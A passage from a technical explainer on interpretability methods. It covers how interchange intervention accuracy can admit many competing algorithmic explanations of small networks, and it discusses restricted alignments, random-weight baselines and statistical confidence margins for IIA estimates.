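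Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, while another can check separately for each of the two combinations in which only one input is true. These algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, some supporting one algorithm and some supporting the other.

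They also started from circuits and found that 85 of the network's possible circuits computed XOR perfectly without the remaining neurons. The activations in each circuit were consistent with an average of 535.8 assignments of logical steps to its neurons, giving about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either. But training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, with no clear further reduction beyond four functions.

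XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs. Ignoring noise, that gives 16 pairings of base and source, and many algorithms can agree on 16 predictions. Language offers far more inputs for telling rival algorithms apart. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size should demonstrate it. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

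Several explanations can also be true together. A network might compute the same quantity in two places, or represent two sets of intermediate variables at once. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so their totals include such cases. They also consider the view that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a network, in which case it need not be unique. But their results show that a perfect IIA is not enough to conclude that an algorithm is *the* one the network uses. A perfect IIA supports the narrower claim that the network's responses match that algorithm under the alignment tested.

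### Restricted alignments, new inputs and untrained networks

Researchers can guard against an overly flexible alignment by restricting its form before the search begins. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the most flexible alignment had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) throughout training and even before it began, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. When the alignment was restricted to rotations, IIA rose along with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training, so the restricted alignment distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't.

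Geiger and colleagues worry that allowing only rotations is too limiting, because a network might encode some variables in more complicated ways. A low IIA would then mean only that the search failed to find the variable. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which strict limits can miss real structure and loose limits can create structure that isn't there, with no principled way to decide how strict to be. Even rotations sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

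Testing on new inputs helps if an alignment that has only memorised how to produce particular outputs would fail on them. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on examples that they had not used for training, and flexible alignments still did well in untrained models. But when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences, IIA was low. An alignment that captured the order of the names should have worked for the new names too. Some alignments do pass demanding tests. Wu and colleagues cite their earlier study of the language model Alpaca, in which IIA was around 85% even on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment.

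To get a baseline for the search, researchers can run it with the same restrictions and number of examples on a copy of the network with random weights. If IIA is 95% in the trained network and 90% in the untrained one, most of the score comes from the search. This control is still needed when the alignment is restricted, because Sutter and colleagues note that even some earlier methods with restricted alignments had scored above chance on random models. The control resembles the comparison with random ablations, but it randomises the network's weights instead of the choice of components.

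The problem that Makelov and colleagues found can arise from the weights of a trained model, so a comparison with an untrained network does not protect against it. They check for it by comparing the swap with one that leaves out the ineffective part of the direction, and by measuring how much the remaining part varies between real inputs. If that part hardly varies, the model probably doesn't use it to carry the variable. Swapping the whole component is another check. If that doesn't change the answer, a direction within the component that appears to control the answer is suspect.

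To tell rival algorithms apart, researchers need swaps for which the algorithms predict different results, such as the one in the equality task whose source begins with two squares. Random pairs may include few such swaps. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for the neurons it leaves out as well as those it includes.

### How many swaps are enough?

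Most studies report IIA as a single number from a sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to attach statistical guarantees to that number. The researcher first specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and how often each should occur in the test. IIA is then the average over that whole population, and the sample provides an estimate of it.

This specification can change the result considerably. In the equality network, a group of neurons that does nothing would score 56% over all pairs of inputs, but 0% over the pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change. Asiaee gives the example of swapping each of an algorithm's variables with probability 0.1 or 0.5. A probability of 0.5 tests much more drastic interventions, so the two scores support different claims.

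If the researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance and draws them independently, the true IIA lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,600 swaps. A difference of 3 points between two alignments, each tested on 1,000 swaps, could therefore easily be due to chance.

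This margin is not valid if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, as is natural in exploratory work. Asiaee uses wider margins that remain valid at every check. The simplest version gives 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A more efficient version takes advantage of results that vary little, and it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to match the population they originally specified.

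When Asiaee applied the method to networks that classify handwritten digits and to circuits in GPT-2 small, some claims of high fidelity held up, but some apparent differences between methods did not. The guarantees cover only the error from testing a limited number of swaps, and they require an alignment chosen without using the test swaps. They cannot show that the alignment is reasonable, because with enough swaps the margin of error would be just as narrow for the perfect scores of Sutter and colleagues' untrained models as for a real discovery.
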